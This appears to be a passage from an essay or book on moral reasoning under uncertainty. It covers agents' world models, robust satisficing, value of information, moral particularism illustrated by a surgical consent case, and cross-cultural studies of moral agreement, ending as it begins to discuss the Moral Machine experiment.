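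Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this can't work for an agent that is good at a wide range of long-term goals. Their result covers any agent, natural or artificial. They use "world model" more narrowly than ethicists would, to mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. (Usage in machine learning varies a lot. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists everything from learned simulators to video generators, and notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.)

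The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. One of their illustrations is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice is a clue to which of the two is more likely to succeed. By varying the goals and recording the choices, an observer can work out the underlying probabilities from the agent's behaviour alone. If *P* is a true probability and *P̂* is the observer's estimate of it, then:

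|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here *n* is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals, and within about 0.03 if it can handle 501. So an agent can't be good at long-term goals unless its behaviour reflects an accurate picture of its environment. This doesn't extend to agents that care only about the immediate results of their actions. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can behave perfectly even if we can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices.

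For rare events, the error allowed by the same formula can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.02, the probability the conservationist should have given to the danger to native plants, the agent with 51 sub-goals could be wrong by about 0.03, so its behaviour could fit a model in which the danger doesn't exist. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent need not have learned about unlikely transitions, but in ethics those are often the ones that matter most.

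The theorem is also limited to finite environments that the agent can observe fully and whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these limits and covers agents that choose partly at random, although an observer can only recover a worse model from them. The theorem doesn't show that the agent *uses* its model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

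The proof shows even less about ethics. It takes the goals as given and applies equally to a doctor and a poisoner, since both need to know what the drugs do. It does establish that good intentions cannot replace a model when the goal is a long way off.

Even then, the model doesn't have to be good everywhere. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that expecting this of a general agent is unrealistic, and that the task is to identify which transitions a particular plan relies on and check those. The conservationist needed to know what this moth ate, but she could have known almost nothing else about moths. A gap elsewhere in the model may go unnoticed until a later plan depends on it.

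### Choosing when nobody knows the odds

Sometimes nobody can say how likely an outcome is. Researchers who advise on floods, water supplies and climate policy call this *deep uncertainty*. They often recommend looking for a *robust* option, one that would turn out acceptably under every model they can't rule out.

Suppose a government is choosing between two policies, and its advisers have narrowed the future down to three scenarios:

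| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 100 | −200 |
| Policy B | 60 | 55 | 40 |

The advisers agree that the first two scenarios are equally likely but have little idea about the third. If its probability is *r*, the expected values are:

- Policy A: 100(1 − r) − 200r = 100 − 300r
- Policy B: 57.5(1 − r) + 40r = 57.5 − 17.5r

A is better only if r is below 42.5/282.5, or about 15 per cent. Suppose the advisers can say only that r is between 5 and 30 per cent. A's expected value could then be anywhere from 10 to 85, while B's stays between about 52 and 57. The government doesn't know which policy has the higher expected value, but it knows that B will turn out tolerably well and that A might be a disaster, which is a reason to choose B.

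Actual studies use far more than three scenarios. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay by Thorstad from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes how planners might choose flood defences. They test each option against a large set of plausible futures, perhaps measuring how often the city floods. The results may suggest options nobody had considered, such as a new arrangement of walls, or show that some differences between futures matter more than expected. The planners then revise the options and futures and repeat the test until they understand the trade-offs. The repetition seems at least as valuable as the rule for choosing at the end, because it gives them a chance to notice what they had missed.

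Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose *robust satisficing*, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances. They think that trying to maximize expected value when nobody knows the probabilities may be a form of self-deception.

If 40 is good enough, robust satisficing favours policy B, which reaches 40 in all three scenarios, while A does so in two. But if the government needs at least 70, it favours A, because B never reaches 70. Someone has to set the threshold, because the table doesn't determine it. If the −200 represents people drowning, it is hard to see how meeting a higher target in the good scenarios could justify the risk.

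Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine two challenges to robust satisficing. The first is that it may seem plausible only because people are tacitly using probabilities. This is a fair suspicion about the example. If the third scenario were an asteroid strike on the capital, few people would choose B to guard against it, and the obvious explanation is that they think r is tiny. B is attractive only if r might well be above 15 per cent, and thinking that it might be is already a rough judgement of probability. But advisers can often make that judgement when they can't give an exact figure.

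The second challenge is to explain why we should settle for "good enough". Suppose a policy C yields 80, 75 and 40. With a threshold of 40, robust satisficing rates B and C equally, although C is better in two scenarios and no worse in the third. Under a rule that rewards robustness but still requires the best option, we would choose C. Mogensen and Thorstad use voting theory as well as decision theory to choose between versions of the norm, and policies A and B suggest why voting is relevant. If each scenario counts as a vote for whichever of the two does better in it, A wins by two to one. If each scenario counts as a vote for each of them that reaches 40, B wins by three to two.

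B is not always the right choice in such cases. A government that faced hundreds of unrelated decisions like this one, with r usually near 5 per cent, would do much better overall by choosing A each time, as long as it could survive the occasional loss of 200. Robustness matters most when a decision is large, rare and hard to recover from.

### Finding out more, or keeping a way back

An agent with a rough model can also try to improve it before acting. The *value of information* is the expected value of her best choice with the information minus the expected value of her best choice without it.

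In the drug case, Jill's best choice without a test is the safe drug, worth 90. With a perfect test, she would know which of the other two is the cure and would get 100 for certain. The test is therefore worth up to 10. If the pain or delay from testing would harm John by more than 10 units, she should skip the test and give him the safe drug.

An imperfect test can be worth much less. Suppose the test is right with probability *a*. If Jill prescribes whichever drug it indicates, the expected value is 200a − 100, by the same calculation as before. With a 98 per cent accurate test, this is 96, which is 6 more than the safe drug gives, so the test is worth 6. With a 90 per cent accurate test it is 80, so she would give the safe drug whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing. Information has value only if it could change what someone does. People in medicine and government easily forget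 this, because ordering another test or report can feel responsible even when everybody knows it won't change the decision.

Information about the government's two policies is worth more. If the government could find out which scenario it was in, it would choose A in the first two and B in the third, for an expected value of 100(1 − r) + 40r. Finding out is worth 12 units when r is 5 per cent, and 36 when r is 15 per cent and the policies are almost tied. So it makes sense to investigate most where the choice is closest and a mistake would be serious.

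When nobody can find out in advance, it may be possible to act in a way that allows a later change of course. Suppose the government can adopt policy A with a cancellation clause. The clause lowers the outcome by 10 units in the good scenarios but limits the loss in the third to 20, so the outcomes are 90, 90 and −20. The expected value is 90 − 110r, which beats B whenever r is below about 35 per cent and beats the original policy A whenever r is above about 5 per cent. The advisers previously had to know whether r was above or below 15 per cent, but the clause lets them be almost sure of their recommendation although they know no more than before. So there is something to be said for Savage's other proverb, that we can cross a bridge when we come to it, provided we will still be able to reverse our decision.

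The clause is useful only if someone notices that the policy is failing and is willing to cancel it. Some acts can't be undone. The conservationist can destroy the moths in an enclosure but not a population that has spread across Queensland. Delay can be irreversible too, because the cactus spreads while she waits. She should compare what each option, including waiting, would make impossible.

### Where the feedback runs out

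Most of these methods depend on feedback. Czerlinski and colleagues could compare Take the Best with regression because they already knew the dropout rates. A government can use a cancellation clause only if the failure shows up in time. Richens and colleagues likewise argue that an agent isn't guaranteed to be competent at long-term goals if it can't feasibly learn how its environment works. Such an agent has to learn as it goes, no faster than the environment responds.

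This is not a serious obstacle for many decisions, because people can see the results. Doctors, for example, can see whether a rash clears up. But a donor who wants to know how bed nets will affect the next thousand years gets no results to learn from, so she can't test a rule of thumb about those effects, even if it has worked well for schools and fish.

*Clues for Consequentialists* contains the most hopeful reply. Burch-Brown argues that Lenman was too pessimistic. Even when we can't predict the results of one act, we can have good reason to think that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we should adopt strategies based on those patterns. A strategy could be a rule, a trait of character or a habit of calculating, and it need not aim at good consequences. Someone who is affectionate towards her friends out of love isn't trying to improve the world, but a consequentialist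 can still recommend being like that.

Random unforeseen effects matter less when an act is repeated many times. In the earlier example, helping one old lady across the road had a foreseen benefit of 10 units and unforeseen effects that averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 100, so it turned out better only about 54 per cent of the time. Over 400 such acts, with independent effects, the foreseen benefits add up to 4,000 units, but the standard deviation grows only to 100 × √400 = 2,000, so the chance that helping is better overall rises to about 98 per cent. One huge act wouldn't have this advantage. Burch-Brown makes a similar point against Cowen, arguing that it is reasonable to worry that larger acts also have larger hidden consequences.

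This is a good answer to simple cluelessness. Burch-Brown acknowledges that it assumes we can treat the events as following some underlying probability distribution. That is reasonable for dice and for the climate, where many small influences cancel out, but Burch-Brown concedes that it is difficult to specify when this will happen.

The result also depends on the average of the unforeseen effects. Suppose they made things 20 units *worse* on average. Each act of helping would then do 10 units of net harm on average, and by the same arithmetic there would be a 98 per cent chance that 400 of them did more harm than good. Repeating a strategy only makes its total effect more likely to match its average effect, whether good or bad. We have no reason to suspect a hidden average harm like this when helping the old lady. Some of the arguments about population and politics are reasons to suspect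 one from bed nets, though others suggest a hidden benefit.

In principle, someone who observed the total consequences of 400 acts could estimate the average to within about 5 units, which would usually be enough to tell a benefit of 10 from a harm of 10. But nobody has observed the total consequences of any act, because even the oldest good deeds are still having effects.

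## Can good moral judgement be written down as rules?

Someone with accurate facts and sound rules might still act badly because she doesn't see what matters. Suppose two surgeons, Ruth and Daniel, are talking to Mrs Lane the evening before a non-urgent knee operation. They have explained the risks, and both believe that nobody should operate without a patient's free and informed consent. Mrs Lane nods, asks twice what time she will wake up, and signs the form without reading it. Daniel thanks her and leaves to see his next patient. Ruth suspects that Mrs Lane is frightened, so she sits down again and asks what is on her mind. Mrs Lane says that her father died under anaesthetic, and that she signed because she thought it was too late to back out.

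Both surgeons heard the same words and accept the same rule. Daniel would never knowingly break it, but he was about to operate on someone who hadn't freely agreed.

The hospital could add a rule that surgeons must ask every patient about her worries, and it probably should. But a frightened patient may say she has none, and someone still has to notice how she says it. Philosophers disagree about whether rules could ever replace this kind of noticing.

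### Where rules run out

Doubts about rules go back at least to Aristotle, who held that moral generalizations are true only "for the most part". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Aristotle thought that no theory could fully address every case, and that judgement "depends on perception". The ability to see what a situation calls for is traditionally called *practical wisdom*.

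McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, defends a modern version of this view, called *uncodifiability*. He argues that however carefully someone turned her moral outlook into a code, she would meet cases where applying it mechanically struck her as wrong. This could happen without her changing her mind, because no formula had ever captured what she thought.

In one of McDowell's examples, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends explains why she might do this, but she has other concerns too, and other facts about the evening could have led her to act on those instead. She stays because she sees her friend's trouble as the *salient* fact, the one to act on. A fixed ranking of her concerns would easily explain her choice, but McDowell denies that anyone could draw up in advance a ranking that covers every predicament.

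A person also can't learn the virtues one at a time. If Ruth had soothed Mrs Lane by playing down the risks, she would have been gentle with Mrs Lane's feelings but ignored her right to know. On McDowell's view, a person is fully kind only if she can tell when a right matters more than someone's feelings.

On McDowell's view, Ruth can judge consistently from one patient to the next without a formula. He calls the opposite assumption a prejudice and answers it with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who is learning to add 2 gets every number right up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. Nothing he had written or said before ruled this out. We are right to be confident that people won't do this, but our confidence rests on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If even arithmetic depends on such a sense, we can't object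 to ethics because it does too.

This shows that Ruth might be consistent without a formula, but not that there isn't one, since there obviously is a formula for adding 2. To argue that there is no formula for moral judgement, McDowell relies on the claim that exceptions will always turn up. The claim is plausible, but the essay treats it as obvious and doesn't prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if moral principles had the same standing as the basic rules of logic, followers of Kant "could sleep easily".

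*Sensibility in applied ethics* (2017), which builds on the work of the philosopher Julius Moravcsik, makes the more practical argument that no set of rules can supply the sense needed to correct mistakes in applying it. A ten-year-old working out the cost of a carpet may put the decimal point in the wrong place and believe the enormous answer, because she has no feel for what the numbers mean. A lung specialist can write a checklist that lets assistants read ordinary X-rays. But the specialist also knows when not to trust the checklist, and the assistants don't learn that from it. Similarly, students who learned only from a diagnostic program with an 80 per cent success rate would end up no better at diagnosis than the program.

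The article describes a checkpoint where soldiers throw civilians' documents at their feet. Their commander could order them to hand the documents back, but a soldier who despises the people in the queue could do that insultingly too. The example is not quite a fair test of rules, because these soldiers may lack respect more than skill. Still, a list of orders probably wouldn't make them treat people decently if they had no idea what the orders were for. The article recommends starting with rules and training soldiers to apply them with some sensitivity.

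### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell. He is the best-known defender of *moral particularism*, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles at all. In a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, Timothy Chappell (2005) points out that particularism has to be more than the advice to pay attention to each case, because that advice is a platitude.

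Moral particularism draws on *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against an act in another, or not count at all. Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with reasons for belief. If something looks red to someone, she normally has a reason to believe that it is red. But if she thinks she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue, and not even a weak reason to believe that it is red.

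Reasons for action seem to vary in the same way. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason *to* do it for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life. Mrs Lane's signature would normally be a reason to operate, but not if she signed only because she thought she couldn't refuse.

Holism threatens even modest principles. An *absolute* principle about promises would make every broken promise wrong overall, whereas a more modest *contributory* principle implies only that breaking a promise always counts against an act, even if something else counts more in its favour. As Levine observes in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, people who can't decide what to think about a case of adultery usually still believe they know which of its features, such as deceit or love, count for or against it. If Dancy is right, they can't be sure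 of that until they have looked at the whole case.

People can still learn from experience. Dancy compares moral experience with knowing the word "and". A competent speaker understands "the smoke rose higher and higher", although "and" doesn't join two separate claims there, because she knows a range of things the word can do. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows a range of differences it can make.

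### Can principles absorb the exceptions?

*Generalists*, who think that moral thought depends on principles, can try writing the exceptions into their principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of replacing "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence". McDowell replies that the new terms will have hard cases of their own, and people do argue about what counts as self-defence.

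Others use a general hedge instead of a list of exceptions. Richard Holton proposes that an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides the one against lying. Mark Lance and Margaret Little propose that lying is wrong in *normal* conditions, which don't include a game where bluffing is part of the fun. These principles may well be true, but whoever applies them must still judge whether another principle overrides the rule or whether conditions are normal. Daniel, for example, thought that the patient had signed and that nothing overrode this.

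A better reply is that a feature can count for an act in some cases and against it in others, but in a regular way. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge suggest that Kant thought so about happiness, which on their reading counts in an act's favour only when it is consistent with the moral law. They also argue that nobody could judge new cases reliably unless there were a limited number of reasons, and of conditions that strengthen or cancel them. A wise person would then implicitly grasp principles she couldn't state, much as a fluent speaker can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical. Critics reply that this assumes too much wisdom, since even a very good judge may fail in a completely new situation.

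Berker (2007) argues in *Particular Reasons* that particularists can't explain what a reason is. They say a reason "counts in favour" of an act, but they deny that any finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict. Without such a formula, Berker argues, it is unclear what "counting in favour" means. This is a fair challenge to Dancy, but Ruth can know that fear matters here without a theory of what it means for something to matter.

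Ross (1930) argues in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* that general rules can identify moral reasons but can't determine which act is right overall. He lists several *prima facie duties*, which hold other things being equal: to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, return kindnesses, distribute happiness justly, help others, improve oneself, and avoid injuring people. Each duty always counts, but other duties can outweigh it. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise if doing so lets her prevent a serious accident.

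A utilitarian might replace the whole list with one rule, to produce as much good as possible. Ross thinks this takes promises too lightly. Suppose that keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good for the person who was counting on it, and breaking it would do 1,001 for somebody else. Most people wouldn't think that one extra unit justifies breaking it. Utilitarians answer that the example leaves out the effect on trust. So suppose, with invented figures, that keeping the promise adds 20 units through greater trust, while breaking it costs 30, and raise the good that breaking it would do for the other person to 1,051:

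- Keeping the promise: 1,000 + 20 = 1,020
- Breaking it: 1,051 − 30 = 1,021

The figures now include trust, and one extra unit still doesn't seem enough.

But Ross has no formula for how much *would* be enough. We can only study the situation until we reach a "considered opinion" that one duty is more pressing than the others. He compares this to judging a poem's beauty, which nobody deduces from the poem's particular merits and defects.

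Ross's list works well for the two surgeons. Once they know why Mrs Lane signed, the duty not to injure her clearly matters more than keeping to the schedule. Particularists therefore haven't shown that no principle covers cases like hers. But Daniel could have known the list by heart and still moved on to his next patient. Even if generalists are right about what makes acts right, people need an ability to follow the principles that the principles themselves don't supply.

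### A better model of other people?

The ability may simply be a better model of other people. Ruth guessed from small signs that Mrs Lane was afraid, and Daniel didn't. He could probably learn to do the same by meeting enough frightened patients.

But even if Ruth had told him about the patient's fear, he might have replied that everyone is frightened before an operation, and that the patient had signed. He would have known about the fear but missed why it mattered. A con artist may recognise fear as well as Ruth does and use it to choose victims. So an accurate model of other people isn't enough for good judgement.

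The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch described a related case. A mother-in-law, M, privately finds her son's wife, D, vulgar and undignified, though M always behaves beautifully towards her. M begins to suspect that she is being snobbish, so she looks again and slowly comes to respect qualities she used to dislike. In a passage quoted in Mockingbird's *Iris Murdoch and the Freedom of Attention*, Murdoch describes M as seeing D not just "accurately" but "justly or lovingly". Philosophers call this effort *moral attention*. M need not have become any better at predicting what D will do, so it is hard to describe the change as an improved model in the usual sense. Accuracy still matters, though, because if D were cruel, a loving view of her that left out the cruelty would be a mistake.

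Perhaps the trickster lacks concern for the victim rather than knowledge. Many philosophers think that perception only gives people information, and that they also need a desire to move them to act. McDowell replies that it is hard to say which desire explains the difference. It can't be concern for patients in general, because Daniel has that too. It might be a desire to live as one should, but nobody can explain what that involves without describing how a good person sees particular cases.

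This seems right about Daniel, who cares about his patients and has to learn when fear undermines consent. It is less convincing about the trickster, who understands the victim's fear and exploits it. McDowell has to deny that anyone could see a situation exactly as a virtuous person does and still act badly. To most people, that will sound more like a definition of seeing clearly than a fact about tricksters. Good judgement seems to require both knowledge and concern, and someone can lack either.

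### Can anyone check it?

If Ruth can't state the rule she is following, it is hard for anyone else to check her judgement. Another surgeon might mistake prejudice for perception, feel sure that an elderly patient doesn't really understand, and override a choice the patient made freely.

Even well-meaning people engage in *special pleading*, interpreting their duties in their own favour without realizing it. To guard against this, generalists recommend that people adopt principles before their interests are at stake and announce them publicly, so that making exceptions later is awkward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by George Ainslie suggesting that such public resolutions help people give up smoking.

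Dancy thinks the only real remedy for bad judgement is better judgement, which means looking again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. Generalists find this unrealistic, and they seem right about the prejudiced surgeon, who would probably see the same thing the second time. McDowell, facing a similar complaint, replies that the view gives people reason to be humble, because selfish fantasy distorts what they see. That is good advice, but it doesn't protect a patient whose surgeon ignores it.

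Principles can distort judgement too. Dancy describes people who refuse to make an obviously correct decision because they can't reconcile it with an earlier one. But according to the encyclopedia, much of the research comparing rules with expert judgement finds that the rules do better, just as simple rules did well at predicting school dropout rates. These findings are a good reason to use a rule for estimating whether a knee operation will succeed. They are a weaker reason to use one for deciding how much a patient's fear should count, because we have no agreed list of right answers to score the experts against.

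Defenders of judgement can reply that many trained skills are hard to put into words, and that we trust people who have shown that they have them. McDowell describes moral teaching as something like an apprenticeship. The pupil sees what to do in a few cases, hears some talk about why, and becomes able to handle new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the common comparison with riding a bicycle underrates how much reasoning good judgement involves. Unlike most cyclists, Ruth can defend what she does. She might point to a simpler case, such as a patient whose family had pressed him to sign. On Dancy's view, that case can't prove that Mrs Lane's consent is defective too, but it can show Daniel how it might be.

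The comparison with skills works best when something can show that the expert was wrong. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right about a shadow on an X-ray, and Mrs Lane can tell Ruth whether she was right about the fear. This is why it was better for Ruth to ask than to cancel the operation on a hunch. A hospital could record how often each surgeon's suspicions are correct, and whether they are wrong more often about some groups of patients.

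No test of this kind can show whether the fear was a good enough reason to postpone the operation. Ruth can ask other experienced surgeons whether they see the case as she does. Their agreement should reassure her somewhat, but less if they all learned from the same teachers and picked up the same prejudices.

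## How much do people agree about morality?

Ruth can ask a few experienced surgeons whether they see a case as she does. Someone who appeals to what *everyone* thinks is making a much bigger claim, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is ever true. John Locke and David Hume took opposite sides without much evidence. Locke wrote in 1690 that, for almost any moral principle, there were whole societies that condemned it. In the next century, Hume claimed that people in all nations and ages had esteemed qualities such as justice, courage and fidelity.

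### Seven values in 60 societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched anthropologists' writings for societies that would prove Locke right, to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

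The 60 societies are a stratified random sample from a large archive of ethnographies, and include the Maasai, the Hopi and the Highland Scots. The researchers gathered 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and all three discussed their differences until they agreed. This produced 962 moral judgements, of which 961 presented the behaviour as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who reportedly admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't intimidated by others. But seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk presented respect for property as good.

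Locke seems to have been wrong about these seven values. But 961 out of 962 is a proportion of judgements, and for many societies there was no judgement about a given value at all:

| Value | Favourable judgements | Societies with evidence (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 |
| Helping family | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Returning favours | 151 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 |
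| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Dividing resources fairly | 17 | 9 |

Many of the gaps are probably just gaps in the archive, since Curry and colleagues found more of the values in societies that anthropologists had written more about. Still, they limit what we can conclude. Suppose we treat the societies with evidence about a value as a random sample of *n* societies, none of which disapproves of it. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the largest share of all societies that could disapprove is:

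1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The answer is about 5 per cent for property, where n is 54, and about 28 per cent for fairness, where n is 9. So the evidence that everyone values fairness is much weaker than it appears from the headline figure.

### How broad categories produce agreement

The coders' instructions made approval easy to find, because an anthropologist's mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as a favourable judgement. This is partly reasonable, since people rarely call something loyalty if they disapprove of it, but the word may be the anthropologist's own rather than one used by the people being studied.

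The categories were also very broad. "Reciprocity" included both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise. A society that expects a murdered man's brothers to kill the murderer and one that expects them to accept an apology would both count as approving of reciprocity. Curry and colleagues also noticed that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and that some allowed people to own other people. On this measure, a society that keeps slaves and one that has abolished slavery can therefore agree that people should respect property. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick similarly worried that people agree widely on the rules of common-sense morality only until someone tries to make them precise.

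A narrow category can make a value seem less common. On the first reading, the two authors found fairness in 59 paragraphs, while the third coder found it in 170 because they counted sharing of any kind. They agreed on only 22. However, all three always agreed on whether a judgement was favourable. Their choices affected how common each value seemed, but probably not whether people seemed to approve of it.

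The theory can also explain exceptions, because it allows for people condemning one form of cooperation when it gets in the way of another. Curry and colleagues explain the Chuuk's admiration for theft as respect for a show of strength. That may be correct, but almost any counterexample will involve some competing value, so it is hard to say what would refute the theory. The psychologist Paul Bloom raises this problem in a commentary published with the study. He mentions utilitarian friends who deny that kinship has any special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues reply that they looked for such views and found none, so these people are probably outliers. Bloom also notes that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, which the seven values don't obviously cover.

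In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies. They listed words and phrases for each value, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness, and had a computer count them in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. It found six of the values in 74 to 90 per cent of the societies, and fairness in 47 per cent.

The larger sample adds less than one might hope. A word count can't distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad". Alfano and colleagues also tested the program on 2,436 paragraphs from the original 60 societies, and it matched the human coders about 80 per cent of the time. But the coders had found family values in only 138 of those paragraphs, so a program that always answered "no" would have matched them on family 94 per cent of the time. The actual program flagged 579 paragraphs for family, 469 of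 them wrongly. It found fairness in 58 per cent of the 60 societies, while the human coders had found it in 15 per cent.

Alfano and colleagues acknowledge the overestimates. They argue that the program probably makes similar errors in the other 196 societies, so the values are probably about as common there. This seems fair, but the passages they read for themselves are more informative. One anthropologist reported that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Two others disagreed about the Navajo. One reported that the Navajo believe every debt must be repaid, while the other reported that they regard help as free and recognise no moral obligation to return it. Since people who studied the same society can disagree about whether it has a value, we should be cautious about precise percentages.

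### One stolen sheep

In another commentary on the 60-society study, the philosopher David Wong uses two Confucian thinkers to show that people who share the same values can still reach opposite verdicts. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict.

We can take the example further by imagining two villages:

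| Question | First village | Second village |
|---|---|---|
| Should people be loyal to their families? | Yes | Yes |
| Should people respect others' property? | Yes | Yes |
| Should a son report his father for stealing a neighbour's sheep? | No | Yes |
| May he take a sheep from an enemy tribe? | Yes | No |
| If he takes a neighbour's sheep by mistake, is he as guilty as a thief? | Yes | No |

A researcher could accurately report complete agreement between the villages or none at all, depending on whether they asked only the first two questions or only the last three. The third question is about how the villagers rank their values, the fourth is about whom those values cover, and the last is a hard case that the general rules don't settle.

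Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a value was present in a society, so they couldn't measure how societies ranked their values. Their impression was that the rankings differed a lot. Some societies seemed to put family before the group, while others put the group first. Some felt an overwhelming duty to take revenge, while others cared more about keeping the peace.

Eriksson and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. They surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 kinds of behaviour, such as singing, arguing and flirting, in 10 situations, such as a funeral or a job interview. The societies ranked these in much the same order of appropriateness. The researchers also asked what someone who disapproved of each behaviour would object to, and compared the half of the societies that put more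 weight on individual welfare and freedom with the half that put less. Answers from the two halves followed almost the same pattern, with correlations of 0.96 for which behaviours seemed vulgar and 0.92 for which seemed inconsiderate.

The same people disagreed much more when they had to choose between values. One question was whether someone should cause a person pain or be disloyal to kin, if those were the only options. Eriksson and colleagues combined the answers to nine such questions into a score for how much people prioritized concerns like preventing harm over concerns like loyalty, authority and purity. National scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. So a Swede and an Ethiopian would probably agree that shouting at a funeral is worse than talking in a park, but they might well disagree about whether to hurt someone or betray a relative.

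This study has limits too. At least 55 per cent of the participants were students, and the average age was 27. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge that the nine questions may not work in quite the same way everywhere. A high correlation also shows only that two groups put things in a similar order. If one society rated every behaviour one point lower than another, the correlation would still be perfect, although the first was stricter about everything. Many of these norms are also closer to manners than to morality.

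Norms about everyday behaviour can also change within a generation. Eriksson and colleagues compared their results with a similar survey from twenty years earlier. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies, but flirting in only four.

People can also agree on a value and still favour whichever version of it suits them. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which two people had to share their earnings after one had done three times as much work as the other. Both presumably approved of fairness, but the one who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought it fairer to divide it equally.

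### Who is covered

In the instructions for the 60-society study, respecting property meant not stealing "from your group at least". According to a source that Alfano and colleagues quote, the Bedouin considered stealing an enemy's cattle something to be proud of, not robbery. So a Bedouin herder and a Swedish farmer could both sincerely say that theft is wrong and still disagree about whether a particular raid was theft.

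People also disagree about this within countries. *Moral Universalism*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, reports on nationally representative surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries. Universalism here is roughly how far people treat strangers the same as those close to them. It varied widely between and within countries, almost entirely because people had different moral views about how to treat different relationships. These samples are much better than Eriksson's for estimating what a whole population thinks.

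Even when people condemn the same act, they may not condemn it everywhere. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people judged a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if an authority had approved it. The seven societies seem to agree partly in not applying their principles universally, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that people share a commitment to universal principles.

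### Does it matter whether he meant to?

Many people in industrialised countries would say that taking a sheep by mistake is obviously less bad than stealing it. *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people elsewhere agree. It compared eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers, with two Western communities, one urban and one rural.

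The weight that people gave to intentions varied substantially, and Barrett and colleagues report that in some cases intentions played no role at all. Medical Xpress (2016), summarising the study, reports that all ten societies still took intentions and circumstances into account, but that the two Western communities gave them more weight. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the pattern familiar from industrialised societies may be a fairly recent cultural norm rather than part of human nature.

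This matters if it is right, because excuses are a large part of everyday moral judgement. But a verdict that ignores intentions may not be a verdict about blame. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, studied how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They found that people understood the difference between deliberate and accidental incest. Yet people expect catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, innocent people suffer punishment, and the whole community has to repair the damage. People were considering two questions at once, who was to blame and what incest meant for society as a whole. An experimenter who asked only "how bad was it?" might get an answer to the second question and mistake it for an answer to the first.

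*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere, including Westerners, judge some matters by actions and outcomes alone. For example, a driver who didn't see the speed limit still has to pay the fine. Barrett's findings are therefore good evidence that societies differ in *when* intentions count, but weaker evidence that they differ about what being at fault means.

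### What forced choices can and can't reveal

Some of the largest studies of moral disagreement use dilemmas. The Moral Machine was an online experiment about what a self-driving car should do in an emergency. In each dilemma, participants chose between the outcomes of the car swerving and continuing. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reports 1.3 million respondents from 233 countries and territories. The sample was not representative, because people chose to take part. Each participant was shown 13 dilemmas, and when researchers later kept only people who had answered all 13 and hadn't repeated the exercise, 51,122 remained.

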